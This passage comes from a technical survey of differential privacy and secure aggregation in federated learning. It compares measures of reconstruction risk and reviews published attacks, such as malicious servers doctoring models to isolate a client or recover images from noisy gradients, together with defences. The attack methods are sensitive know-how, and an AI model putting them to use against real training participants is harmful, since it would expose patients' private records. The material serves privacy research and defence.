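The second objection is that a raw success rate counts imputation as leakage. Guerra-Balboa and colleagues trained a classifier on 49,000 public records and used it to guess the race of people in a census dataset and the ethnicity of patients in Texas hospital data. The classifier never used the protected model's output, yet it was right 81 per cent of the time for the census and 73 per cent for the hospitals.

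### Reconstruction advantage

Guerra-Balboa and colleagues propose to measure reconstruction advantage (RAD) instead. This is the attacker's success rate when the target's record is in the training data, minus the success rate when another record from the same population takes its place:

RAD = Pr[success with the target's record] − Pr[success with another record instead]

The attacker has the same background knowledge in both cases, so subtracting one success rate from the other removes whatever they could have guessed anyway. If the insurer's guess about whether the woman smokes is correct 85 per cent of the time when she takes part and 80 per cent when she does not, the advantage is 5 percentage points. The census and hospital attacks had an advantage of 0.

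For any attacker, whatever they know about the target, Guerra-Balboa and colleagues proved that

RAD ≤ (e^ε − 1 + 2δ) / (e^ε + 1) × (1 − c)

where c is the probability that two people drawn at random have identical records. If c and δ are negligible, the limit is 0.46 at ε = 1 and 0.999 at ε = 8. It has to be this high because it also covers attackers who hold the whole record and want to know only whether it was used.

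The limits are much lower for an attacker who knows nothing about the particular target. When δ = 0 and all candidates are equally likely, the limit on RAD is exactly Swanberg and colleagues' limit minus the blind-guess rate. For ten candidates at ε = 1, the attacker can be right at most 23 per cent of the time, with 10 percentage points coming from guessing and 13 from the model. The two approaches therefore give the same limit on how much the model can reveal, but RAD measures that part separately.

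In the tests with handwritten digits, the measured advantage stayed within the limits for all three kinds of attacker, and came close to the limit when the attacker knew the digit or held the whole image. Another test used noisy sums of people's weekly working hours, which ranged from 0 to 100. When the researchers counted any guess within 100 hours as correct, the raw success rate was 100 per cent, although the sums gave the attacker no advantage.

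What the attacker knows also affects how much noise a project needs. Suppose the hospitals run DP-SGD for 100 steps on all their records and want to limit the advantage of an attacker with ten candidates to 0.1. Guerra-Balboa and colleagues calculate that σ must be 22 if the attacker knows nothing specific about the target. Their limit that holds whatever the attacker knows would require a σ of about 36.

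The researchers also compared local DP methods on location data from Porto, with 3,052 possible places. At the same ε, a method that encodes each place as a string of ones and zeros gave attackers a much smaller advantage than a method that usually reports the true place and sometimes a random place. This agrees with Hayes and colleagues' finding that ε alone does not determine the risk of reconstruction.

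RAD suits a patient deciding whether to take part, because it measures the risk that participation adds. It leaves out imputation, which can harm her whether or not she takes part.

### Who and what the guarantee covers

The e^ε bound applies only to observers who see the output after the noise is added. It therefore limits what the server can reconstruct in local DP, but not in central DP, where the server receives the raw updates.

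The bound covers every kind of access for observers who see only the noised output. Hayes and colleagues' limit for DP-SGD assumes that the attacker sees the noisy gradient from every step, so it also holds for a client that sees only some versions of the model and for a customer who can only query it. The bound also covers attackers who know less about the other patients. Cummings, Hod and colleagues (2024) prove limits in *Attaxonomy* for an attacker who knows only what the population looks like.

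The bound also applies only to the chosen unit of privacy. As with membership, a guarantee for single records gives weaker protection to a detail, such as a date of birth, that appears in several of a patient's records.

Relatives can cause a similar problem, because Swanberg and colleagues' limits hold only if the records under attack are independent of each other, and a woman's genetic data resemble her sister's. If both sisters are in the registry, the model may reveal more about a shared gene than a guarantee for one patient would suggest. A guarantee for single patients also doesn't prevent property inference, because the traits of a whole dataset barely change when one patient leaves.

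## The case for protecting features but not membership

At ε = 8, differential privacy barely limits membership inference, but it leaves an attacker practically no chance of recovering a record with 40 bits of uncertainty. Some researchers therefore propose adding only enough noise to prevent reconstruction. They accept that attackers may find out whose records the model trained on, in exchange for better accuracy. Their argument has four premises.

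1. Participation is not secret, or revealing it does no harm.
2. The attacker does not have the record and knows little about what it contains.
3. The record holds so much information that this little knowledge does not help.
4. Preventing reconstruction takes much less noise than hiding membership, so the model is more accurate.

### Is participation secret?

Margaryan and Gupta (2026) argue in *Ball Differential Privacy* that in many settings others may already know that a person contributed data, and the real concern is what that person's record contains. Training a phone keyboard model is one example. The server sees which phones send updates, so it already knows who takes part, and taking part reveals little beyond owning the phone.

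The case for protecting only features does not fit the four hospitals. The public can know that hospital C takes part, but must not learn that a particular woman is in its registry, because that would reveal her diagnosis. When each client is one person, a list of clients is also a list of the people in the data, but an institution can announce its own participation and still need to hide which patients are in its data.

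### What does the attacker already know?

Ziller, Mueller and colleagues defend the second premise in *Reconciling privacy and accuracy in AI for medical imaging* (2024). They argue that hospitals guard their scans closely, and that an attacker who already had a patient's scan would have little reason to attack the model. They also think patients probably worry more about reconstruction than about membership inference, though they cite no patient survey.

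But an attacker who already holds a record can still learn something from a membership test. An insurer with a woman's routine chest X-ray might discover that she took part in a cancer study. The attacker may not need the whole record, as the 2026 audit of medical models showed for some emergency patients.

Protection against reconstruction also has trouble with attackers who already hold most of a record. As in the insurer's case, ε = 8 guarantees almost nothing when only a yes-or-no diagnosis is missing. Supporters can plausibly reply that few attackers know this much about a scan, but the reply is less plausible for tables, because insurers, employers and relatives often know many of the fields.

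### How much information does the record hold?

Ziller, Mueller and colleagues (2023) note in their preprint *Reconciling AI Performance and Data Reconstruction Resilience for Medical Imaging* that a medical image can contain several million bits of information. Knowing what scans generally look like rules out most possible images but leaves far too many to guess from.

But an attacker may want to know only whether the image shows a tumour, and hiding a yes-or-no answer takes as small an ε as hiding membership does, so the saving in noise disappears. The third premise is therefore much more plausible for a whole photograph than for the most sensitive fact in it, and it is weak for a patient record with 20 fields.

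### Apple's two attackers

Bhowmick, Duchi and colleagues (2018), a team mostly at Apple, gave the first full statement of the argument for protecting features but not membership in federated learning in *Protection Against Reconstruction and Its Applications in Private Federated Learning*. They consider two attackers. One is a curious insider, such as an employee, who can see every update a phone sends but knows little about its owner. The other is a powerful outsider who sees the shared model and may know a great deal about someone.

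Each attacker faces a separate layer of noise. The phone applies local DP with a very large ε, often in the hundreds or thousands, which is meant to stop the insider from reconstructing the owner's data. The server then limits the length of each update, sums the updates and applies central DP with a small ε. Bhowmick and colleagues consider a small ε essentially the only effective protection against the outsider. Their design therefore leaves membership exposed to insiders but hides it from everyone else.

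For the insider, they require the chance of reconstruction to stay low whatever message the phone sends. This rules out Gaussian noise, which can occasionally produce a very revealing message, so they use mechanisms with δ = 0, where the e^ε bound applies to every message.

How large ε can be depends on how many values the attacker wants to recover. Suppose they want k values, such as a coarse version of a photograph, and the similarity of a guess to the truth is the cosine of the angle between them. For a cosine a of up to about 0.7, Bhowmick and colleagues proved that

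Pr[cosine ≥ a] ≤ e^(ε + b) · (1 − a²)^(k/2)

Here b describes the attacker's background knowledge. The attacker considers no answer more than e^b times as likely as it would be under pure guessing, so b is 0 if every direction seems equally likely.

With 1,000 values and no background knowledge, the chance that a blind guess reaches a cosine of 0.5 is at most about 3 in 10^63. At ε = 100, which would not meaningfully protect membership, the limit is still about 9 in 10^20. With 20 values, the limit for a blind guess is 5.6 per cent, and at ε = 3 the formula exceeds 1, so it gives no guarantee.

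Background knowledge has the same effect as a larger ε. If b is 50 in the example with 1,000 values, the limit at ε = 100 also exceeds 1. A factor of e^50 amounts to only about 72 bits of knowledge about the 1,000 values. Anyone who knows what photographs look like has far more than that, because neighbouring pixels tend to be similar. The proof is sound, but b is hard to estimate for real data.

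### The word-history example

Typed text is even less uniform than photographs, since everyone uses the same common words. Bhowmick and colleagues therefore analyse it separately. They represent a person's history as a list of ones and zeros that records which words in a dictionary the person has used. In their model, the chance that someone has used the jth most common word is

min(1, m / j)

where m is a minimum amount of data that the phone must collect before it takes part. With m = 100, everyone has used the 100 most common words, half of people have used the 200th, and 1 per cent have used the 10,000th.

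The attacker guesses a list of words. Precision is the share of guessed words that the person used, and recall is the share of the person's words that the attacker guessed. A reconstruction succeeds only if both reach their thresholds. With a dictionary of 10,000 words and m = 100, the average person has used about 560. An attacker who always guesses the 560 most common words gets about half right without seeing any update, so the thresholds must be well above one half.

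To beat such thresholds, the attacker must guess many of the rarer words correctly, and the chance of doing so by luck falls exponentially as m grows. Differential privacy limits any increase in this chance to a factor of e^ε, so ε can grow in proportion to m. Bhowmick and colleagues recommend that a phone contribute only once its owner has sent enough messages, that the messages be varied, and that ε be at most a small fraction of m.

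This protects the history as a whole. Whether someone typed a single revealing word, such as the name of an HIV drug, is another yes-or-no secret, and a large ε hardly protects it. The model also treats words as independent, but a person who types one medical term is likely to type others.

### The image and language experiments

In the experiments, each phone's update has a length and a direction, and the phone randomizes them separately. It reports the length on a coarse scale and occasionally gives a wrong value. It replaces the direction with a random one that usually leans slightly towards the true direction. With handwritten digits and ε = 500, this lean only guarantees a cosine of at least 0.017 between the two, which allows an angle of 89 degrees. The server averages many updates, so the random parts largely cancel and the shared lean remains.

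Bhowmick and colleagues tested models on four tasks. They trained the first two models in the table from scratch and adapted the other two from existing models.

| Task | Weights trained | ε for the direction |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 3.3 million | 50 to 500 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 1.1 million | 100 to 5,000 |
| Flickr photographs in 100 categories | 1.3 million | 50 to 5,000 |
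| Next word in Reddit comments | 13.4 million | 100 to 10,000 |

The length had its own budget of ε = 10. With large budgets, the models were nearly as accurate as those from ordinary federated learning, but with smaller budgets they were substantially less accurate. In a simpler simulation with 500 weights, the model was essentially no better than guessing until ε reached about 62. The fourth premise therefore holds here, because the models were useful with loose budgets but not with tight local ones.

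The experiments measured accuracy and did not include attacks, so the evidence for protection comes from the formula. At the largest budget for CIFAR-10, the formula guarantees very little protection for a single picture. Each simulated phone held 500 pictures of 1,728 values each. Even for an attacker with no background knowledge, the version of the bound for higher cosines excludes only reconstructions of one picture with a cosine above about 0.998, which are nearly perfect copies. For all 500 pictures together, it excludes any cosine above about 0.11. The first figure would matter more to a person with one especially private picture.

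In three of the experiments, the central ε was between 1.76 and 3, but the researchers calculated these values as if the server were sampling from 10 million users. The Flickr dataset had only 200,000 pictures. A smaller federation would need more noise for the same central guarantee.

Repeated participation also weakens the local guarantee, because the privacy budgets for each update add up. A phone that sends one update at ε = 500 has a total ε of 500, while a hospital that sent 100 such updates would have a total of up to 50,000, so the design suits phones better than hospitals.

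### Medical images with very large budgets

Ziller and colleagues tested the argument on three medical datasets. RadImageNet has more than 1.3 million CT, MRI and ultrasound images, which the model sorts into 165 categories. HAM10000 has 10,015 photographs of skin lesions, and the model predicts which need immediate treatment. MSD Liver has just 131 CT scans, on which the model outlines the liver and any tumours.

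The researchers calculated or measured the risk from three attackers:

- The worst-case attacker has the target image itself and needs only to match it to what the training reveals.
- The relaxed attacker does not have the image. They have an algorithm that returns either a perfect copy or a failure, and they must decide which it is.
- The realistic attacker runs the server and controls the model and the training settings, but knows nothing about the images except their dimensions.

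For the first two attackers, the table gives theoretical upper limits. For the realistic attacker, it gives the measured success of an attack that inserts extra layers into the model, makes each client train on one image at a time, and divides the weight gradient by the bias gradient. An image counts as recovered if its structural similarity (a standard measure of how alike two images are) to a reconstruction exceeds 80 per cent. A perfect model would have a performance score of 100 per cent. For the liver scans, the first score is for the liver and the second for tumours.

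| Dataset | ε | Performance | Worst-case limit | Relaxed limit | Tested attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RadImageNet | 1 | 65.0% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0% |
| | 8 | 68.8% | 0.04% | 0.01% | 0% |
| | 32 | 70.0% | 13.2% | 4.0% | 0% |
| | 10^12 | 70.8% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| | No DP | 71.8% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| HAM10000 | 1 | 15.6% | 0.03% | 0.01% | 0% |
| | 8 | 37.5% | 1.2% | 0.04% | 0% |
| | 20 | 42.8% | 22.3% | 0.8% | 0% |
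| | 10^9 | 52.0% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| | No DP | 51.7% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| MSD Liver | 1 | 42.8% / 1.0% | 1.7% | 1.0% | 0% |
| | 8 | 74.7% / 3.0% | 18.0% | 3.7% | 0% |
| | 20 | 79.1% / 5.6% | 74.2% | 27.4% | 0% |
| | 10^9 | 91.2% / 29.7% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| | No DP | 91.6% / 28.4% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The figures, which are the same in the preprint, support the fourth premise most clearly for small datasets. At ε = 20, the liver model was practically useless for finding tumours, while at ε = 10^9 it was statistically indistinguishable from a model trained without differential privacy. Ziller and colleagues conclude that training on sensitive data without differential privacy is negligent, since even the tiny amount of noise added at ε = 10^9 stopped a known attack with almost no loss of performance.

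In a further test, the noise at ε = 10^15 was too weak to stop the attack, which recovered 39 per cent of the liver scans with a similarity of at least 90 per cent. The attack recovered none that closely at ε = 10^12 or below.

### Why the attack failed when the limit was 100 per cent

The 0 per cent and 100 per cent figures are for attackers with different knowledge. Suppose a client scales an image's gradient down to length 1. If the gradient has 100,000 entries of similar size, each is about 0.003. The client then adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to every entry, the same relative amount as in the HAM10000 attack test at ε = 10^9. The noise is about six times as large as the entry itself, so an attacker who divides one entry by another gets a meaningless picture.

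An attacker who already has the image can calculate its gradient and take the dot product with the noisy one. If the client trained on the image, the 100,000 small signals add up to 1, which is 50 times the noise's standard deviation of 0.02, so the attacker can be practically certain. The attacker can use the same calculation to pick the right image from a short list. Noise that prevents an attacker from reconstructing an image can therefore leave membership exposed, along with any secret that has only a few possible values.

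The result also does not show that reconstruction is impossible at ε = 10^9. The tested attack treats every pixel separately and uses no knowledge of what scans look like. A better attack could remove some of the noise by using the similarity of neighbouring pixels or an image generator. In the preprint, Ziller and colleagues wrote that their attack could be considered sufficient for all current attack scenarios, but the discussion in the published version omits this claim. In both versions, they warn that future attacks may come closer to the theoretical limit and that nobody should treat the results as permission to use arbitrarily large privacy budgets.

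In other respects the test favoured the attacker. A client that inspected the model would notice the extra layers, and realistic batches make the attack much weaker. With batches of 3,328 images and no noise, the attack recovered less than 5 per cent of the RadImageNet images. But the guarantees cover single images, and some RadImageNet patients contributed several, so the guarantee for a patient may be weaker.

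### A membership attack on noisy records

A malicious server can infer membership when the privacy budget is loose. Nguyen, Lai and colleagues (2023) describe such an attack in *Active Membership Inference Attack under Local Differential Privacy in Federated Learning*. Each client adds noise to its records before training on them. The server already holds the target record and tries to determine whether a particular client has it.

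1. The server makes many noisy copies of the target record, using the same noise method as the client.
2. It trains a small part of the model so that one chosen neuron responds to these copies and stays inactive for other records from the same population.
3. It sends this model to the client, which trains on its noisy records as usual and returns the gradient.
4. If the chosen neuron's gradient is not zero, the server concludes that the client holds the record.

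The attack takes one round and changes only a small part of the model. It works because the noise leaves some relationships between a record's fields intact, and the neuron learns to detect them. Nguyen and colleagues report high success rates even with small budgets, and report that enough noise to stop the attack significantly damaged the model. They also point out that clients often rely on the server to choose the noise method and ε, which gives a dishonest server the information it needs for the first step.

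No attack can exceed the limit set by a correctly applied guarantee, but at ε = 8 that limit allows near-certainty about membership. The attack shows that a server can, in practice, exploit the extra leakage that larger privacy budgets allow.

Supporters of feature protection can answer that they never promised to hide membership. That is a fair reply for a phone keyboard, but only if the server has no short list of possible records. A server with ten candidates could prepare a neuron for each and see which one activates, so the membership attack would reconstruct the record.

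### Reconstruction despite on-device noise

*Local Differential Privacy is Not Enough* (You, Dong and colleagues, 2025) describes a direct attack on the contents of the records. A malicious server designs the model that a client trains and needs only one noisy update from that client. Earlier attacks of this kind put so much image information into the gradient that the client had to shorten it drastically, and the noise then obscured what was left. The new attack avoids this problem in several ways.

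- A segmentation program inside the model finds the main object in each image and blacks out the background, so the gradient carries less information and the client shortens it less.
- A special layer directs each image's gradient to a single neuron, which keeps the images separate. Adding more neurons does not make the gradient longer.
- Some entries of the gradient would be exactly zero without noise. From their values, the server can measure how much noise the client added.
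- The model repeats the bias gradient hundreds of times. The server averages the copies to remove most of the noise before it divides.
- The server adjusts the image to match statistics hidden elsewhere in the gradient, then sets pixels that are probably just noise to black.

Scaling down the gradient does not by itself prevent the division from working, because the scaling factor cancels, just as the step size does in an ordinary update.

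The reconstructions had an average similarity to the originals of 0.84, on a scale from 0 to 1, for batches of 16 photographs from the large public collection ImageNet at a stated ε of 10. Random images scored 0.21, and five older attacks scored between 0.07 and 0.21. These scores compare the reconstructions with the blacked-out versions of the originals, so they do not measure what the attack lost in the background. Some of the reconstructed images showed nothing recognisable.

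The stated ε of 10 is misleading. You et al. set the standard deviation of the noise to 2C/(nε), where C is the maximum length of the gradient and n is the number of records the client holds. With C = 10, n = 1,000 and ε = 10, this gives 0.002. But the update in the attack averages only 16 images. Even if the client clipped each image's gradient to length C separately, replacing one image could change the average by 2 × 10 / 16 = 1.25, which is 625 times the noise. For a single update, that corresponds to an ε of about 200,000.

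The attack therefore does not refute a genuine guarantee of ε = 10. It is better evidence about the loose budgets that feature protection relies on. It also does not contradict Ziller and colleagues' results. Their values of ε cover all of training, so the ratio of noise to maximum gradient length is a better comparison than ε. That ratio was 0.02 in their skin-image test and 0.0002 in You and colleagues' attack. Reconstruction becomes possible at some noise level below the one Ziller and colleagues used, and an attacker who removes noise skilfully will succeed at a higher noise level than one who does not.

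Clients can defend themselves in ways that do not depend on ε. You et al. suggest checking the model for malicious structures and using secure aggregation, and they found that larger batches made the reconstructions worse. A hospital can inspect a model before training on it, but a phone owner would have to rely on someone else to do so.

### Ball-DP: hiding a record among similar ones

Large values of ε make it difficult to say what a guarantee still protects. Margaryan and Gupta instead keep ε small and narrow the set of records among which the noise must hide the true one. Ordinary differential privacy requires the result to be nearly as likely if any record replaces the true one, however different it is. Their version, Ball-DP, keeps the inequality that defines differential privacy but requires it to hold only when the replacement is within a chosen distance r of the true record. The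 name comes from the ball of radius r around the record. If r is large enough to cover every possible pair of records, Ball-DP is the same as ordinary differential privacy.

Suppose the hospitals measure distance by age and blood pressure and set r = 5. A patient aged 63 with a blood pressure of 140 is exactly 5 away from one aged 60 with 136, so the guarantee covers that pair. At ε = 2, an attacker who considers the two equally likely can guess which one the model trained on correctly at most about 88 per cent of the time, ignoring δ. A patient aged 48 with a blood pressure of 120 is 25 away from the 63-year-old. In Margaryan and Gupta's method, ε grows in proportion to distance, so it is 10 for this pair, and the attacker can be almost certain which of the two the model trained on.

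The method trains a model and then adds Gaussian noise to its weights. For the simple models the researchers study, moving one record by a distance r shifts the weights by at most an amount proportional to r, so halving r halves the noise needed. Within a ball of radius r, the e^ε bound on reconstruction still holds, as long as the blind-guess rate is also calculated for an attacker who already knows which ball the record is in.

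Margaryan and Gupta tested Ball-DP on seven public datasets, with ε = 2 and δ = 10⁻⁶. They first used an existing neural network to convert each text or image into a list of numbers. They then set r to the 50th or 95th percentile of the distances between records with the same label.

| Dataset | Ball-DP, 50% radius | Ball-DP, 95% radius | Ordinary DP |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News (news topics) | 86.2% | 86.1% | 85.6% |
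| BANKING77 (bank customers' queries) | 63.6% | 52.2% | 27.1% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 73.7% | 73.4% | 66.5% |
| Emotion (short messages) | 30.1% | 28.9% | 24.6% |
| IMDb (film reviews) | 62.1% | 60.7% | 56.3% |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 83.6% | 83.3% | 78.4% |
| TREC-6 (types of question) | 25.0% | 24.1% | 20.4% |

Accuracy rose on every dataset, by 0.6 to 36.5 percentage points at the smaller radius. For most datasets, accuracy was only slightly lower at the larger radius, so a project would have little reason to choose the smaller one.

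The researchers also tested an attacker who knew every other training record and had narrowed the target down to ten candidates inside the ball. A random guess would be right 10 per cent of the time. At ε = 2, the theoretical limit was 20.2 per cent, and the attacker was right 8 to 18 per cent of the time with Ball-DP and 9 to 15 per cent with ordinary DP. At ε = 8, the difference was larger on some datasets. For the film reviews, the attacker was right 41 per cent of the time with Ball-DP at the smaller radius and 33 per cent with ordinary DP. The ordinary method used a smaller radius in this test than in the accuracy test, so the two sets of results do not measure exactly how much extra risk comes with each gain in accuracy.

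Ball-DP does not protect labels, because Margaryan and Gupta treat two records with different labels as infinitely far apart. In the hospitals' model, the label is whether the patient relapsed, which may be the most sensitive field in the record. The hospitals would also need to choose r without looking at the private records, or protect that choice. The method so far covers only simple models that one party trains and releases once, whereas federated training releases a new model in every round.

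Hiding among similar records protects unusual patients least. If hardly anyone resembles a patient, the ball around her record contains few plausible alternatives, so an attacker who learns which ball she is in learns most of what is in the record.

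## Secure aggregation and server-side noise: what each leaves exposed

Secure aggregation hides each client's update from the server but does not protect the sum or the finished model. Central differential privacy, in which the server adds the noise, protects the finished model but lets the server read every update. Projects can combine the two, although a dishonest server can get around both.

### Masking with three hospitals

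Suppose hospitals A, B and C have updates of 5, 3 and 4 for one weight. The arithmetic wraps around at 100, so 102 becomes 2 and −2 becomes 98. Each pair of hospitals agrees on a secret random number: 60 for A and B, 25 for A and C, and 81 for B and C. In each pair, the hospital that comes first in the alphabet adds the number to its update, and the other subtracts it from its own.

| Hospital | Update | Masks | Message to the server |
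|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | +60, +25 | 90 |
| B | 3 | −60, +81 | 24 |
| C | 4 | −25, −81 | 98 |

The server adds the messages and gets 212, which wraps around to 12. This is the correct total, because every mask appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign.

The messages reveal only that the updates add up to 12. Any three updates with that sum fit the messages equally well. For example, if the updates had been 1, 1 and 10 and the masks 60, 29 and 83, the server would have received the same three messages.

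*Communication-Computation Efficient Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2020) tested a membership attack on single messages from clients training on small photographs. Without masks, 60 to 70 per cent of the records that the attack labelled as members were members. Masking lowered this to about 50 per cent, the same as guessing.

### Testing the sum for a known record

The masks do not stop an attacker from testing the sum of the updates for a known record. Suppose the model has three weights, and the attacker holds a record that would change them by (0, 4, 0). Hospital A's update is (3, 1, 0) and hospital B's is (−2, 0, 1). Hospital C's is (1, 4, 0) if the hospital trained on the record and (1, 0, 0) if it did not.

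| | Sum | Squared length | Squared length after subtracting (0, 4, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| C trained on the record | (2, 5, 1) | 30 | 6 |
| C did not | (2, 1, 1) | 6 | 14 |

Subtracting the record's change shortens the sum if the record was in the data and lengthens it if not, as with a single client's update. The attacker does not need to know which hospital contributed what. The test on combined updates in MELLODDY's risk analysis exploited the same weakness.

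Secure aggregation also does not protect against attacks on the finished model, because it produces the same model as ordinary training, apart from small rounding effects.

### How well a server can tell two updates apart

The other clients' updates do make the test on the sum harder, because they act like noise. Ngo, Östman and colleagues (2024), in *Secure Aggregation is Not Private Against Membership Inference Attacks*, measured how much protection this noise gives. They wrote the sum as

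what the server sees = target's update + sum of the other updates

and analysed it as if the target had used local DP, with the other clients supplying the noise.

In their experiments, an honest-but-curious server knows that the target sent one of two possible updates and tries to work out which. The server simulates 25,000 client updates to learn what they usually look like, then subtracts each candidate from the sum and checks which remainder looks more like a typical sum of the other clients' updates. The researchers simulated 100 clients, of which 60, 70 or 90 took part, and attacked only the first round of training. One model had 210 weights and used census records, and the other had 7,850 weights and used handwritten digits.

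On the census records, the server could keep both its false-positive and false-negative rates as low as 0.5 per cent. It did even better on the digits. Having 90 clients instead of 60 helped only slightly.

Differential privacy limits how accurate a membership attack can be, so auditors can calculate a minimum ε from these error rates. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (2026) also uses this limit for auditing. A true-positive rate of 99.5 per cent and a false-positive rate of 0.5 per cent require ε to be at least 5.3 if δ is negligible. Using other thresholds, Ngo and colleagues found that even at ε = 7, δ would have to be above 0.1, far too large for a useful guarantee. They ran 5,000 trials for each starting model, too few to demonstrate an ε much above 7, so the true value could be higher.

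The protection is weak because a model usually has far more weights than there are clients. Let d be the number of weights and n the number of other clients. If Δ is the distance between the two most distinguishable updates, measured in standard deviations of the noise, Ngo and colleagues estimate that

Δ ≥ 2√(d / n)

Each weight adds a little to the server's evidence. To reduce Δ to 1, at which the server would still be right 69 per cent of the time, a project would need at least four other clients for every weight, or 31,400 for the digit model and 4 million for a model with a million weights.

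The experiments favoured the server because its two candidates were the most distinguishable pair among thousands of simulated updates. Each candidate was also a client's whole update, based on about 300 people in the census test. Two updates that differ by a single patient's record would be much closer together. The results therefore show that aggregation cannot hide an update from a server choosing between two very different candidates, but they do not measure the risk to one patient. However, the server saw only one round and would learn more from several.

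An earlier analysis, *How Much Privacy Does Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation Guarantee?* (2022), used mutual information to measure how much the sum of client updates reveals about one client's data on average. Ngo and colleagues object that the paper's limit on this leakage cannot be calculated in practice.

### What a merged result reveals about donors

*Privacy-preserving federated tensor decomposition of single-cell immune data* (Faes, van den Berg and Amir Haeri, 2026) measures what remains exposed when a project publishes only a merged result. The method finds patterns of gene activity that vary from person to person across many types of immune cell. Each site summarises its donors' data as ten patterns, and a coordinator merges these into ten shared ones. The privacy tests used data from 261 people, 162 of whom had lupus.

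The attacker holds a person's gene-activity data and tries to reconstruct that data from the patterns. The patterns fit the donors they came from slightly better than they fit other people, so a small reconstruction error suggests that the person was one of those donors. The attack's AUC was 0.906 when the coordinator could see each site's patterns and 0.609 when it could see only the merged ones. Faes and colleagues simulated the effect of secure aggregation rather than running the cryptographic protocol.

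When the coordinator could see each site's results separately, the AUC was 0.98 for sites with 20 donors but only 0.61 for sites with 130. The AUC for the large sites was almost the same as for the merged result. This suggests that aggregation helped mainly by hiding results based on only a few people, so small hospitals have the most to gain from it.

The researchers also used donors' scores on the shared patterns to predict their ancestry (AUC 0.81) and sex (AUC 0.65), and they warn that secure aggregation does not prevent such predictions. But an attacker needs a person's gene-activity data to calculate the scores. The same prediction might also work for people who never took part, in which case it is imputation rather than a leak from the donors' records.

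Differential privacy could have limited the remaining membership risk, but with so few donors, any meaningful amount of noise hid the patterns. Faes and colleagues estimate that differential privacy would become realistic with about 1,000 or more donors.

In *FPLIER*, Malpetti, Berchtold and colleagues (2026) weakened membership attacks on a similar method without adding noise. Their approach depends on how many independent directions the training data cover. Suppose a study measures three genes in two patients. All mixtures of the two patients' measurements lie on a plane, and a third patient's measurements will almost certainly lie off it, so an attacker can tell that the third patient was not in the study. If the researchers add enough public records to cover all three dimensions, this check no longer works, because any patient's measurements can be formed by mixing the training records.

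One simulated consortium had 1,032 private samples from three kidney-cancer cohorts and 10,316 public samples. As public data filled in the missing directions, the attacks' performance fell close to random guessing. This defence is easy to add where suitable public data exist, but it gives no formal guarantee against better attacks.

### A server that sends different models

Kerkouche and colleagues showed that an honest-but-curious server can sometimes single out a client by comparing many rounds with different participants; a malicious server can do it in one round.

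The server supplies the model that each client trains, so it can influence the updates that go into the sum. *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency* (Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese, 2021) showed that a server can send the target the ordinary model and everyone else a doctored one that produces an update of zero. If the target is hospital A in the masking example, B and C contribute 0 and the sum is A's update, 5. The server can then try to reconstruct A's records as if there were no masks.

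This attack works with any number of clients. It does not break the cryptography, because the security proof shows only that the server learns nothing beyond the sum.

Clients could notice that their updates were zero. In a subtler version, the server changes only a few of the model's weights and uses them to test whether the target trained on a particular record. The test was about 99 per cent accurate for batches of up to 128 images, and the changes are hard to distinguish from normal training.

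Pasquini and colleagues discuss three checks:

- Clients can refuse to send an update that is zero throughout. Too few clients then remain for the server to remove the target's masks. This stops the simple attack but not the subtler one.
- Clients can exchange signed fingerprints of the models they received and stop if any differ. The signatures prevent the server from altering the fingerprints as it passes them on. This sometimes adds an extra exchange of messages to a round.
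- Clients can calculate each mask from both their shared secret and the model they received. If two clients have different models, their masks no longer cancel. This adds no extra messages.

Suppose the hospitals use the third check, and the server sends A the ordinary model and B and C the doctored one. A calculates masks of 60 and 25 as before, but B calculates 17 for the mask it shares with A, and C calculates 44. The mask shared by B and C still cancels, because they received the same model. The sum is 5 + (60 − 17) + (25 − 44) = 29, and the server can't learn anything about A's update from it.

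The checks that compare models require a trustworthy way for clients to learn one another's public keys. They are also hard to use in systems that let clients train on different versions of the model at the same time. They only ensure that every client receives the same model, so a server can still send all the clients a model designed to extract records. Hospitals would have to inspect the model itself to detect that.

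### What central DP leaves open

With central DP, hospitals A, B and C would send 5, 3 and 4 to the server without masks. The server might add noise of −1.7 to the sum and publish 10.3. Anyone who sees only the published result can't easily tell whether a particular record (or hospital, if that is the unit of privacy) contributed to it. The server still has all three updates. If hospital C trained on one woman's record, the server can recover her age and blood pressure from C's update by division, however much noise it adds afterwards.

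Clients also have to trust the server to add the noise. Pasquini and colleagues point out that a malicious server can leave it out.

*Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (Naseri, Hayes and De Cristofaro, 2022) compares central and local DP against membership attacks. Four clients trained each model on small photographs, shopping records or hospital discharge records. Local DP protected single records with ε = 8.6 and central DP protected whole clients with ε = 5.8, so the two budgets are not directly comparable. In the attacks below, the attacker interferes with training to make members easier to identify. Random guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

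| Data and protection | Model's accuracy | Attack by a client | Attack by the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, none | 82% | 75% | 91% |
| Photographs, local DP | 68% | 55% | 53% |
| Photographs, central DP | 69% | 52% | Not tested |
| Shopping, none | 84% | 68% | 82% |
| Shopping, local DP | 65% | 54% | 62% |
| Shopping, central DP | 70% | 55% | Not tested |
| Hospital discharges, none | 56% | 66% | 71% |
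| Hospital discharges, local DP | 48% | 58% | 59% |
| Hospital discharges, central DP | 45% | 52% | Not tested |

With either method, clients' attacks did little better than random guessing. Naseri and colleagues did not test attacks by the server under central DP because it relies on a trustworthy server. They conclude that the protection need not reduce accuracy much, but the models lost 8 to 19 percentage points, which many hospitals would consider a lot.

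The accuracy under central DP is surprisingly high. Enough noise to hide one client in a group of four would normally obscure the contributions of the other three as well. The measured attack results are therefore more convincing than the stated ε.

Neither local nor central DP prevented property inference. The researchers trained models to recognise gender from photographs of faces, while an attacker tried to infer whether another client's photographs showed people of a particular race. Local DP with ε = 10.7 made no significant difference. With ten clients, central DP at ε = 8.1 lowered the attack's score only from 87 to 85 per cent. At ε = 4.7, the gender model was only 57 per cent accurate.

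Local DP failed to hide the trait because it hid only the effect of single photographs, and the trait appeared in many of them. Client-level noise can hide such a trait in principle, but here a privacy budget loose enough for useful training was too loose to hide it.

### Combining masks with shared noise

If each client adds a small share of the noise before masking its update, nobody has to trust the server with raw updates or rely on it to add noise. To give the sum noise with a standard deviation of σ, each of n clients adds noise with a standard deviation of

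σ / √n

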